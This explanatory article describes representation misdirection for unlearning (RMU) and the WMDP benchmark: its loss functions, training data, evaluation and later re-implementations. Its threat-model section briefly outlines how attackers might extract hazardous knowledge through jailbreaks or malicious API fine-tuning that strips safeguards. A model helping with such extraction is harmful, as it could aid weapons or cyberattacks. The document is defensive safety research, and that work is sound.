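# Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU): the original method and its results on the WMDP benchmark

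## What the method was built to do

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) retrains a large language model so that it loses one chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest, an aim researchers call unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU as a defence against people who might use a language model to help them build biological weapons or attack computer systems. The paper also introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures how much a model knows in and around those subjects.

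*The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language announcement from the Center for AI Safety, describes the benchmark's makers as a consortium of over twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners, which the Center convened with the data company Scale AI. The announcement dates from the first release in March 2024, when the test had 4,157 questions and the method was an earlier one called CUT. RMU replaced CUT in April, and the test shrank to its present size, so scores from the two releases are not exactly comparable.

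RMU targets the numbers a model computes on the way to producing text, whereas most safety training targets the text itself.

### Layers, hidden states and norms

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a correction to every vector and adds it. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, which many papers call an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit has the highest predicted probability of coming next. Li and colleagues tested RMU on three models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. The smallest, Zephyr-7B, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers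 per token.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the hidden state of a word late in a sentence can reflect the words before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each token separately. Roughly, it multiplies the hidden state by a table of learned numbers, called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another table of weights. Li and colleagues changed only MLP weights because they thought a model's knowledge is stored in the MLPs.

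A hidden state, like any vector, has a length and a direction. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, 4,096 for Zephyr-7B. A vector's direction is the vector divided by its norm. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Doubling it gives (6, 8), which has norm 10 and the same direction, while (4, 3) has norm 5 and a different direction. One of the more interesting questions about RMU is whether it works by changing the norm of hidden states or their direction.

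Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on further text. The trainer chooses a loss, a number that is small when the model behaves as wanted, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. RMU's loss is instead small when the model's hidden states on hazardous text are close to a fixed, scaled random vector and its hidden states on ordinary text are close to their values before fine-tuning.

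### What the WMDP questions cover

Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions that might come up along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

| Subject | Questions | Ground covered | Did RMU target it? |
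|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1,273 | History of biological weapons, virology with both medical and harmful uses, research on enhanced pathogens, viral vectors, knowledge that widens access to dangerous agents | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Background knowledge, then the stages of an attack from gathering information to keeping control of a machine | Yes |
| Chemical security | 408 | General knowledge, sourcing, synthesis, purification, analysis, deployment | No |

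About 1,240 questions in the cybersecurity part cover the stage at which an attacker finds a weakness and prepares a way to use it, while only 20 cover reconnaissance. Li and colleagues emphasized that stage because they consider it often the hardest, and because a finished exploit soon spreads to people with much less skill. Many of these questions require the model to interpret program code or captured network traffic. This is partly a reading skill that ordinary programming also uses, so it is hard to remove without impairing ordinary programming.

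WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests proxies for dangerous knowledge, because a public test of truly dangerous information would itself help attackers. The WMDP paper sorts knowledge into three bands. The harmless band is textbook biology and general computer security, which a model should keep. The dangerous band is information that would directly enable an attack, which no model should supply and which the test leaves out. WMDP's questions come from the band in between. They cover precursors of dangerous knowledge (published research that someone would have to understand first), neighbours of it (chemistry questions close to the sensitive boundary), or components of it (single parts of a cyberweapon). The hope is that a model that loses the middle band will also lose much of the dangerous band.

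The authors dropped questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists also checked the biology and chemistry questions, and outside lawyers helped review the whole set against US export controls. The authors kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set, which let them test whether the public questions are a good proxy for sensitive ones. Models scored about the same on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence for biology, but it is limited because the same process generated both sets. The authors report no such comparison for cybersecurity or chemistry.

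Li and colleagues hold that a low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about precursors to hazardous knowledge probably doesn't know enough to help with the hazardous work itself. A model that answers them well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. It may also have memorised the facts without understanding them, since many biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using high scores as a trigger for testing by human specialists.

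A model can score badly on WMDP because it lacks the knowledge or because training has disturbed the process by which it gives answers, and the score is the same in either case. This ambiguity matters more for a model trained with RMU than for an untouched one. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning, and they also tested their models in other ways.

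### How a model gets its score

The tester gives the model a question with four options labelled A to D and no worked examples (a "zero-shot" format). Whichever of the four letters has the highest logit counts as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing yields 25% on average. Li and colleagues used a standard open-source tool, lm-evaluation-harness, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's results.

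A model cannot avoid a WMDP question by refusing. Even if it would decline to discuss the subject in conversation, it still assigns a logit to each answer letter, and the tester takes the highest as its answer. WMDP therefore measures knowledge separately from willingness to share it, which suits a method meant to remove knowledge. A model whose free-form writing on the subject has turned to gibberish still receives a score, probably near 25%.

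A model that guesses on WMDP's four-option questions should score about 25%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points on the 1,273 biology questions and about one point on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. A score of 27% on either set is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, while 31% is far enough above 25% to tell apart.

The questions are now a standard test. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a UK government collection of ready-made tests, includes all 3,668 questions in a form anyone can run.

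### What should survive: MMLU and MT-Bench

Removing knowledge from a model is easy if its other abilities don't matter, because ruining the whole model also removes what it knows about weapons. Li and colleagues therefore also had to measure what the model should keep, and they chose two tests that were already widely used.

The first is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 four-choice questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. The questions span 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them form the test set. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. MMLU uses the same scoring rule as WMDP,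 but scores can vary with the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with a few worked examples in its prompt and about 37.7% without them (zero-shot), so RMU's zero-shot results are comparable only with other zero-shot results.

Besides the overall MMLU average, Li and colleagues looked at four subjects close to the hazardous material: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. Collateral damage should show up in these subjects before it shows up in the average. But the subjects are small. Every MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions, and with only 100, a score near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so a change of three or four points in a single subject may be noise.

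MT-Bench tests whether the model still converses sensibly and follows instructions, which multiple-choice questions cannot measure. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories including writing, reasoning, coding and the humanities. The second turn builds on the first. A strong model, in RMU's case a version of GPT-4, grades the replies from 1 to 10, and the grades are averaged. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

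The MT-Bench paper also reports faults in GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 sometimes preferred whichever of two answers came first, and in a small trial on mathematics questions it accepted wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt. The preference for the first answer does not affect RMU's scores, because the judge graded each reply alone. However, grading replies alone can miss fine differences between them, and the scale can shift when the judge changes. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing safety after fine-tuning, uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge, so its MT-Bench scores should not be compared directly with RMU's. Later work collected in the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) has found persistent biases in other judge models too. A fall of several points on MT-Bench certainly means damage, but a fall of a tenth of a point, on 80 questions, probably means little.

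Researchers still use this combination, at least for the multiple-choice tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with RMU on the same two measures, accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU.

### The attacker the authors had in mind

A threat model specifies who the attacker is and what they can reach. Li and colleagues assumed a company that keeps its model's weights private and serves the model through an API, an interface through which customers send and receive text. The attacker sees output tokens and perhaps logits, but never the hidden states or the weights. They could get hazardous information in two ways. One is jailbreaking, finding an input that gets past the model's training to refuse. The other is fine-tuning through the API, where the provider lets customers train a copy of the model on their own data and a malicious customer uses this to remove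 the safeguards or add dangerous knowledge.

The provider controls the last step before anyone uses the model. It can run unlearning on the original model before release, and again on a customer's fine-tuned copy just before serving it.

The authors preferred removal to refusal because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where a successful jailbreak can extract it. They also considered filtering hazardous text out of the data before the model's first training. But a customer could add the missing material later through the API, and filtering doesn't help anyone working with a model that somebody else has already trained. The argument for removal is sound only if unlearning deletes the knowledge. If a method only blocks the model's usual path to an answer, a jailbreak may still extract the knowledge, and the method's advantage over refusal is only a matter of degree.

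The choice has two drawbacks. The first is that much of the knowledge has good uses, and a model that forgets how attacks work becomes less useful to security engineers as well as to intruders. Li and colleagues propose to pair unlearning with structured access, under which ordinary customers get the unlearned model and vetted ones, such as virologists or security professionals, get the original. The provider must then verify who its customers are, much as banks do. The second drawback is that people who download a model's weights can retrain it, and Li and colleagues concede that this can restore the missing knowledge. RMU was therefore never a defence for openly released models, although all three models they tested it on were open.

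### Why chemistry stayed in

The WMDP paper uses chemistry questions to measure models' chemical knowledge but does not try to remove that knowledge. The stated reason is that the reduction in risk was less certain to outweigh the loss of general ability.

The choice to apply RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry is not obvious. *The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* describes most cybersecurity knowledge as useful for both attack and defence. It singles out biology as the field with whole categories of mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, that a model could forget without becoming much less useful. By that reasoning, biology is the natural target and cybersecurity is a doubtful one, perhaps no better than chemistry. Because RMU never targeted chemistry, accuracy on the benchmark's 408 chemistry questions gives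 a rough check on how far the forgetting spreads.

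## The training objective, step by step

RMU's loss is the sum of a forget loss on hazardous text and a retain loss on ordinary text. Li and colleagues took the idea of training on hidden states from representation engineering, which is research on reading and steering a model's behaviour through these states.

RMU uses two copies of the model. The frozen model keeps its original weights and serves as the reference. The updated model starts out identical, and training changes some of its weights.

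### The forget loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is one passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, a collection of hazardous text, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in it. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the hidden state that the updated model computes for token $t$ at the loss layer, ℓ. The target vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length one, so multiplying it by the steering coefficient $c$ gives a vector of length $c$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over passages.

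For each token in a hazardous passage, the trainer computes the squared distance between the hidden state and the target $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$ by summing the squared differences between their entries. It then averages over the tokens in each passage, and over passages. The loss is zero only if the hidden state equals the target for every token in every passage.

Before training starts, the trainer draws each entry of $\mathbf{u}$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and divides the vector by its norm, then keeps $\mathbf{u}$ fixed. Li and colleagues describe $\mathbf{u}$ as a unit vector with independent, uniform entries. No vector can strictly be both, so rescaling after the draw is the natural reading. The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ is random because Li and colleagues had come to believe that the length of the hidden states was responsible for the unlearning.

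The forget loss uses the same target for every token, whether it is "the" or the name of a virus, and regardless of whether the passage is accurate. Training can therefore only pick up what the hidden states of hazardous text have in common and move those states toward the target. If the updated model matched the target exactly, the layers above ℓ would receive the same vector for every token and could not distinguish one word of the passage from another.

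Gradient ascent, a more obvious way to make a model forget, trains the model to increase the usual next-token loss on the unwanted text instead of reducing it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the standard approaches. The next-token loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped being useful on the subject, and other abilities may suffer. RMU's forget loss has a minimum of zero at a known point, so its gradient shrinks as the hidden states approach that point.

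### The retain loss and the full loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The passage $x_r$ now comes from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, which holds ordinary text, and $L_r$ is its length in tokens. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the frozen original model's hidden state for the same token at the same layer, so each token has its own target.

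To protect general ability, Li and colleagues penalized changes to the hidden states on ordinary text rather than training the model to predict that text well. They did this because the forget loss disturbs hidden states, and a penalty of the same kind counters it directly. RMU never changes the layers above ℓ, so if the hidden states at ℓ on a passage are unchanged, the model's predictions on that passage are unchanged too. A small drift in the hidden states will usually change the predictions only slightly, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

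The full loss adds the two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes changes to the model's activations on ordinary text. It was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. The worked example below compares the sizes of the two distances to show why the weight is so large.

### One training step

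Before the first step, the trainer loads both copies of the model and draws $\mathbf{u}$. Each step then goes like this:

1. The trainer takes a small batch of hazardous passages, say from biology, and runs it through the updated model. The squared distances from $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$ at layer ℓ give the forget loss. The frozen model plays no part here.
2. The trainer takes a batch of ordinary passages and runs it through both models. The squared distances between the two sets of hidden states at layer ℓ give the retain loss.
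3. The trainer multiplies the retain loss by $\alpha$ and adds the forget loss.
4. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, gives a gradient. The trainer uses it to nudge each trainable weight in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. The next step uses a cybersecurity batch, and the step after that returns to biology.

At the first step the two models are identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are both zero, and the update follows the forget loss alone. The retain loss begins to affect the updates at the second step, once the two models differ.

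Alternating between subjects also reduces the risk that later updates undo some of the earlier unlearning. If the trainer finished biology before starting on cybersecurity, no term in the loss would preserve the biology unlearning during the second half.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model used four numbers per token instead of 4,096, and the trainer drew (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4). The squares of these entries sum to 1.26, so the norm is about 1.12. Dividing each entry by the norm gives $\mathbf{u}$ ≈ (0.178, 0.802, 0.445, 0.356). With $c$ = 6.5, the value for Zephyr-7B, the target $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$ is about (1.16, 5.21, 2.90, 2.32).

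Now take one token of hazardous text whose hidden state is (1, −1, 0, 2).

| Entry | Hidden state | Target | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.16 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −1 | 5.21 | −6.21 | 38.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.90 | −2.90 | 8.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.32 | −0.32 | 0.10 |

The squares add up to about 47, which is this token's forget loss. The hidden state has a norm of 2.45 and lies almost at right angles to the target, so training has to turn it as well as lengthen it. If the next update moved it a tenth of the way to the target, the distance would shrink to 0.9 of its previous value, and the loss would fall to 0.9² × 47, about 38.

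For the retain loss, if the hidden state of a token of ordinary text has drifted from the frozen model's by (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Multiplying this by 1,200 gives 24, and adding the forget loss brings the full loss to about 71.

The ordinary token has drifted only 0.14, while the hazardous token is 6.9 away from its target, yet the drift contributes half as much to the loss as that distance does. An update that brought the hazardous token all the way to its target, a move of nearly seven units, would lower the forget term by 47. Because squared drift is multiplied by 1,200, the update would reduce the total loss only if the ordinary token's squared drift stayed below 47/1,200 ≈ 0.039, which is a drift of about 0.2.

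### One layer in the loss, three layers in training

The loss depends only on the hidden states that layer ℓ outputs. The weights of later layers cannot affect it, so training does not change them. Training could in principle update every layer up to ℓ, but Li and colleagues found that updating layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ was enough. They changed only the MLPs in those layers, and each of the three MLPs can supply part of the shift toward the target.

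RMU updates the weights of only three layers, to save memory and to make it possible to run on larger models. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a gradient for every weight. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), it also stores two running averages for every weight. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of every layer it passes through. RMU needs to store all of these for only three layers.

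Updating only part of each MLP saves even more memory. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a later study of RMU-style methods, follows the original setup and updates only the down-projection matrices, citing memory efficiency. The down-projection is the last weight matrix in an MLP. It converts the MLP's longer internal vector, whose entries are called neurons, into a vector the size of a hidden state. In Zephyr-7B, this matrix has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 59 million. The matrices from three layers total 176 million, or 2.4% of the model's 7.2 billion weights. At two bytes per number, their gradients and running averages take up about 1 gigabyte, compared with 43 for the whole model. The frozen copy takes up about 14 more, but the two copies differ only in three layers, so a careful implementation could share the remaining weights.

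An MLP's earlier weight matrices determine how strongly each neuron responds to a token, and the down-projection determines what vector the neuron then adds to the hidden state. When RMU changes only the down-projection, every neuron in layer ℓ−2 responds exactly as it did in the original model but adds a different vector.

This makes it possible to say what a successful update looks like. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the list of neuron values for some token and $W$ the down-projection, so that the MLP adds $W\mathbf{a}$ to the hidden state. Training replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, and the MLP now adds an extra $\Delta W\,\mathbf{a}$. In the simplest case $\Delta W = \mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$ for some vector $\mathbf{v}$ with one entry per neuron, and the extra piece is

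$$\Delta W\,\mathbf{a} = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}$$

This is the target vector multiplied by a weighted sum of the neuron values. For both losses to be small, that sum has to be large on hazardous text and close to zero on ordinary text. Real training spreads the change over three layers and may not find a solution this simple, but RMU can still work only to the extent that hazardous and ordinary text activate different neurons. If both kinds of text produced the same pattern, no choice of $\mathbf{v}$ would separate them, and any reduction in the forget loss would increase the retain loss. The choice of the two sets of text therefore matters a good deal.

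### The hazardous text

For biology, the forget set consists of the papers used to write WMDP's biology questions. They come from PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical research.

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty phrases such as "binary exploitation" and "red team". To filter out irrelevant results, they had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed offensive content it held, and kept only those that scored 9 or more. They instructed the model to treat a passage that merely concerned hacking, such as one from a textbook or software licence, as unrelated if it lacked enough detail to act on. The resulting corpus consists more of procedures than of concepts. Li and colleagues describe no human check of the ratings. Mixtral-8x7B was also one of the three models to which they later applied RMU.

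The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists about 24,500 entries in the biology forget set and 1,000 in the cybersecurity forget set.

Training uses little of this data. Li and colleagues tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates but gave no batch size for RMU. Dang and colleagues, who re-ran the method, used 500 updates with four passages each, and cut passages off at 512 tokens for biology and 768 for cybersecurity. If such a run alternates evenly between the subjects, it covers 1,000 passages from each, which is the whole cybersecurity corpus once and about 4% of the biology corpus. RMU takes little compute partly because it doesn't have to train on every fact it is supposed to remove.

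Li and colleagues also released forget sets for three harmless subjects, economics, law and physics, so that other researchers could test unlearning methods. They built these sets from openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level, which they cut into paragraph-length pieces. They removed front and back matter, citations, and most equations and exercises. They picked subjects that are fairly distinct from the rest of MMLU, unlike the two hazardous subjects.

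### Why the questions stayed out of training

Li and colleagues left the WMDP questions out of the forget set, although using them would have been simplest. They contrast unlearning hazardous knowledge with unlearning for copyright or privacy, where the people doing the unlearning typically know exactly which text to remove. No one has a complete list of hazardous knowledge, so the method has to remove a whole field using a limited sample. Training on the test questions would show only that it could remove that sample.

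Nor would suppressing the answers to WMDP's questions touch the more dangerous knowledge that they stand in for.

The training text is closer to the test for biology than for cybersecurity. The biology forget set contains the papers that the biology questions are based on, though RMU did not train on the questions themselves. The cybersecurity corpus comes from a keyword search.

*SHRED* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, tried to measure how well the forget corpora cover the WMDP questions. For each question, it checked whether any word of seven or more characters in the correct answer appeared in the forget corpus. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, but many of these matches were coincidences in which the word appeared in an unrelated context. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial share of the questions depend on knowledge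 from outside the corpora, and that this helps explain why unlearning methods give such different results on WMDP.

Coincidental matches inflate this crude measure, but it can also miss questions that test skills the corpus covers. Many cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret code or network traffic, and these cannot match if the correct answer is a short value with no long word in it. The gap between the two subjects is probably better evidence than either figure.

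Poor coverage also matters less for RMU than for a method that works fact by fact. *SHRED* assumes that the tested knowledge came from the forget corpus, whereas Li and colleagues claim only that the corpus approximates the subject of the questions. RMU can affect a question even if its answer doesn't appear in the training text, as long as the question's wording produces hidden states similar to those of the forget set. It can therefore also miss a question that reads like ordinary programming.

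### Why Wikitext was the better retain set

Li and colleagues first built a retain set for each subject. For biology, they sampled general biology papers from PubMed, excluding the forget papers and anything that matched keywords from the question topics. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for six ordinary subjects, including databases, operating systems and web development. These sets seem the right choice because they cover related knowledge that a model should keep.

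In practice, RMU did better with Wikitext, a standard dataset of Wikipedia articles, so Li and colleagues used it. They argue that the retain set should differ clearly in content from the forget set, or the model relearns what it has just lost. This can happen even though the retain loss teaches no facts, because it pushes the updated model to reproduce the frozen model's hidden states. On text close to the hazardous subject, those hidden states carry some of the knowledge that RMU is trying to disrupt.

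If the retain set included a paper on plant viruses, many of its words, such as "genome", "host" and "protein", would also be common in the forget set, and their hidden states at an early layer would probably be much alike in both sets. The forget loss would pull these hidden states toward $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$, while the retain loss, with 1,200 times the weight, would pull them back toward their original values. Wikipedia articles on varied subjects produce this conflict far less often.

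Li and colleagues give no scores for the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They offer some evidence that Wikitext protects more than just encyclopaedia prose. While training Yi-34B, they tracked the norms of hidden states on the forget sets and on the unused subject-specific retain sets. The norms on hazardous text rose sharply after around 200 updates, while those on general biology and computing text stayed close to the frozen model's, even though none of that text entered the loss. However, a hidden state can change direction without changing its norm, and an average over general biology can hide damage to the few topics closest to the hazardous ones.

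When Wikitext is the retain set, the loss does not mark the boundary between dangerous and introductory virology, and Li and colleagues concede that RMU then cannot determine exactly what to unlearn and what to keep. They released the subject-specific sets hoping that later methods would make better use of them. Wikitext has remained a common choice. For example, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) used the test portion of WikiText-2, the smaller edition, as its retain set.

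### Where the released model and later versions depart from the formulas

The formulas leave open some choices that anyone re-running RMU has to make. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a 2024 training programme for alignment researchers, examines the Zephyr model that CAIS released and describes the code behind it, including three details relevant to the objective.

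In the code, ℓ = 7 means the output of layer 7, which is also the input to layer 8. The note's measurements fit this. On hazardous prompts, the hidden states of the original and the released model diverge abruptly at the start of layer 8, and the norm jumps at the same place. Software for these models usually counts layers from zero, in which case "layer 7" is the eighth of Zephyr's 32. An experimenter who misreads the convention will train layers that are off by one, which may not matter much but will make results harder to compare.

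The note also confirms that the code changes only the output weights of the MLPs, as *Beyond Forgetting* does. Li and colleagues wrote less specifically that they focused unlearning on the MLPs, which could include the input weights.

The last detail is that the released model has two target vectors, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, where the published formula and algorithm have a single $\mathbf{u}$. The two are less different than the word "random" suggests. Because every entry lies between 0 and 1, every possible $\mathbf{u}$ points into the same corner of the space. A standard measure of agreement between directions is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For two long vectors drawn this way, it is close to the average product of two independent entries divided by the average square of one:

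$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_{\text{bio}}, \mathbf{u}_{\text{cyber}}) \approx \frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75$$

That is an angle of about 41 degrees. So if the trainer drew both vectors by the published recipe, RMU pushed the model's activations on biology and cybersecurity text toward separate targets in broadly the same direction. If the entries had come from a normal distribution centred on zero, two vectors of 4,096 entries would almost always be nearly perpendicular.

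Researchers also differ in how they compute the distance. Dang and colleagues write both terms as squared lengths, like Li and colleagues, but call them mean squared errors. The mean-squared-error function in common software such as PyTorch also divides the squared length by the number of entries in the vector. In the four-number example, this would reduce the forget loss from 47 to 11.8 and the weighted retain loss from 24 to 6. Both terms shrink by the same factor, so their balance stays the same. AdamW rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so the smaller total has almost no effect on training.

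Averaging over tokens is less innocent. Li and colleagues measure each token's distance from the target and then average the distances. Dang and colleagues define the hidden state of a passage as the average over its tokens and measure one distance from that, and *Beyond Forgetting* does likewise, reading the vectors from the output of the MLP at layer 7. For a passage of $L$ tokens with hidden states $h_t$ and average $\bar{h}$, the two versions are related by

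$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\|h_t - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 \;=\; \|\bar{h} - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\|h_t - \bar{h}\|_2^2$$

The last term measures how far the tokens are spread around their average. The original loss includes this term, which pushes all tokens toward one point, but the averaged version omits it. Two tokens on opposite sides of the target, each three units away, would score 9 under the original loss and 0 under the averaged one, even though neither is at the target and the model could still distinguish them. A model trained on the averaged loss may therefore keep more of the difference between words than the original method is meant to leave.

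Training settings also vary. Li and colleagues did not publish a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so later teams chose one or took it from earlier work. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which uses RMU as one of its baselines, departed furthest from the original settings.

| | Dang and colleagues | *Beyond Forgetting* | *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* |
|---|---|---|---|
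| Passages per batch | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Longest passage, in tokens | 512 (biology), 768 (cybersecurity) | 500 | 256 |
| Updates | 500 | 500 | 90 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Chosen by search |
| Weighting of the two terms | One α on the retain loss | A separate α for each subject | α on the retain loss, 1 − α on the forget loss |

The α in the last row is not directly comparable with the α in the original form. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, α lies between 0 and 1, and dividing the loss by 1 − α gives the original form with a retain weight of α/(1 − α). Zephyr's retain weight of 1,200 corresponds to an α of about 0.9992 on that scale.

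## Whether the direction of the target matters

RMU's predecessor, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), pushed hidden states in a carefully chosen direction. Li and colleagues came to think that the choice of direction had very little effect, and used a random one in RMU.

### CUT and the novice direction

CUT rested on the idea that a model's hidden states contain a direction that corresponds to not knowing a subject. To find this direction for a keyword such as "penetration testing", Li and colleagues ran two short prompts through the frozen model, one telling it that it was a novice at the subject and one telling it that it was an expert. They subtracted the second hidden state from the first:

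$$h_{\text{control}} = M_{\text{frozen}}(p_{\text{novice}}) - M_{\text{frozen}}(p_{\text{expert}})$$

The biology keywords were the topic categories of the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity keywords were six phrases such as "malware analysis" and "reverse engineering". For each update, the trainer picked one of these control vectors at random and trained the hidden state on hazardous text toward

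$$M_{\text{frozen}}(x_f) + c \cdot h_{\text{control}}$$

The aim was to move each hidden state some distance from expert toward novice and leave the rest of it alone.

On Zephyr-7B, CUT reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on its cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, cybersecurity from 45.8% to 29.2%, and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. When the Center for AI Safety announced Li and colleagues' results, it claimed that CUT had reduced WMDP scores to random chance, which is 25%, but only Zephyr's cybersecurity score fell that far. The other three scores are four to six points higher, too large a difference to be due to luck on more than a thousand questions.

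In an appendix to the final paper, Li and colleagues report that the unlearning came from the greater length of the hidden states on hazardous text, not from the direction of the control vector. A random vector performed about as well as the novice direction and needed no keywords or prompts.

### What the published numbers can show

Li and colleagues report this finding without scores. They did not publish a comparison that replaces the novice direction with a random one and holds everything else fixed, or one that keeps the direction and varies only the length. The two versions of the paper report scores for CUT and for RMU, but the WMDP questions changed in between.

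One side experiment does allow a comparison on the same questions. In both versions, it removes a harmless subject from Zephyr-7B and tests the resulting model on MMLU, which did not change between versions. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy of the original model, then CUT, then RMU.

| Subject removed | That subject | Closely related subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 / 22.2 / 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 / 33.5 / 29.2 | 58.6 / 56.6 / 57.1 |
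| Law | 56.7 / 22.9 / 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 / 32.4 / 37.0 | 58.6 / 50.8 / 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 / 29.0 / 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 / 36.8 / 41.2 | 58.6 / 56.1 / 55.0 |

Neither method was consistently better. CUT removed slightly more knowledge of physics and law, while RMU preserved more of the related subject in law and economics. These results are roughly what we would expect if the direction hardly mattered.

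It is weak evidence, though, because several things changed between CUT and RMU. For Zephyr, the retain weight went from 5,000 to 1,200 and the steering coefficient from 50 to 6.5. The steering coefficients are on different scales because CUT multiplies $c$ by a difference of hidden states, which need not have length one.

RMU also removed the frozen model's hidden state from the target. Under CUT, the targets for two different words in a hazardous passage differed by exactly the difference between their original hidden states, whereas under RMU every word has the same target. A random direction may therefore have done as well as the novice direction partly because RMU's target discards the original content. The scores are not enough to determine how much this change contributed.

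### How random u is

Because $\mathbf{u}$ has no negative entries, any two draws point in broadly the same direction. They share a component along the fixed direction in which all entries are equal.

The calculation below is not a published result. It uses only the recipe in Li and colleagues' paper. Let $x$ be the vector before rescaling, with $d$ independent entries drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The average entry is 1/2, and the average squared entry is 1/3. When $d$ is large, sums over the entries settle close to their expected values, so

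$$\|x\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d/3}, \qquad \sum_i x_i \approx d/2$$

Now take the all-equal direction $\mathbf{e}$, the vector of length one whose entries are all $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its cosine with $\mathbf{u}$ is

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\sum_i x_i / \sqrt{d}}{\|x\|_2} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}/2}{\sqrt{d/3}} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 0.87$$

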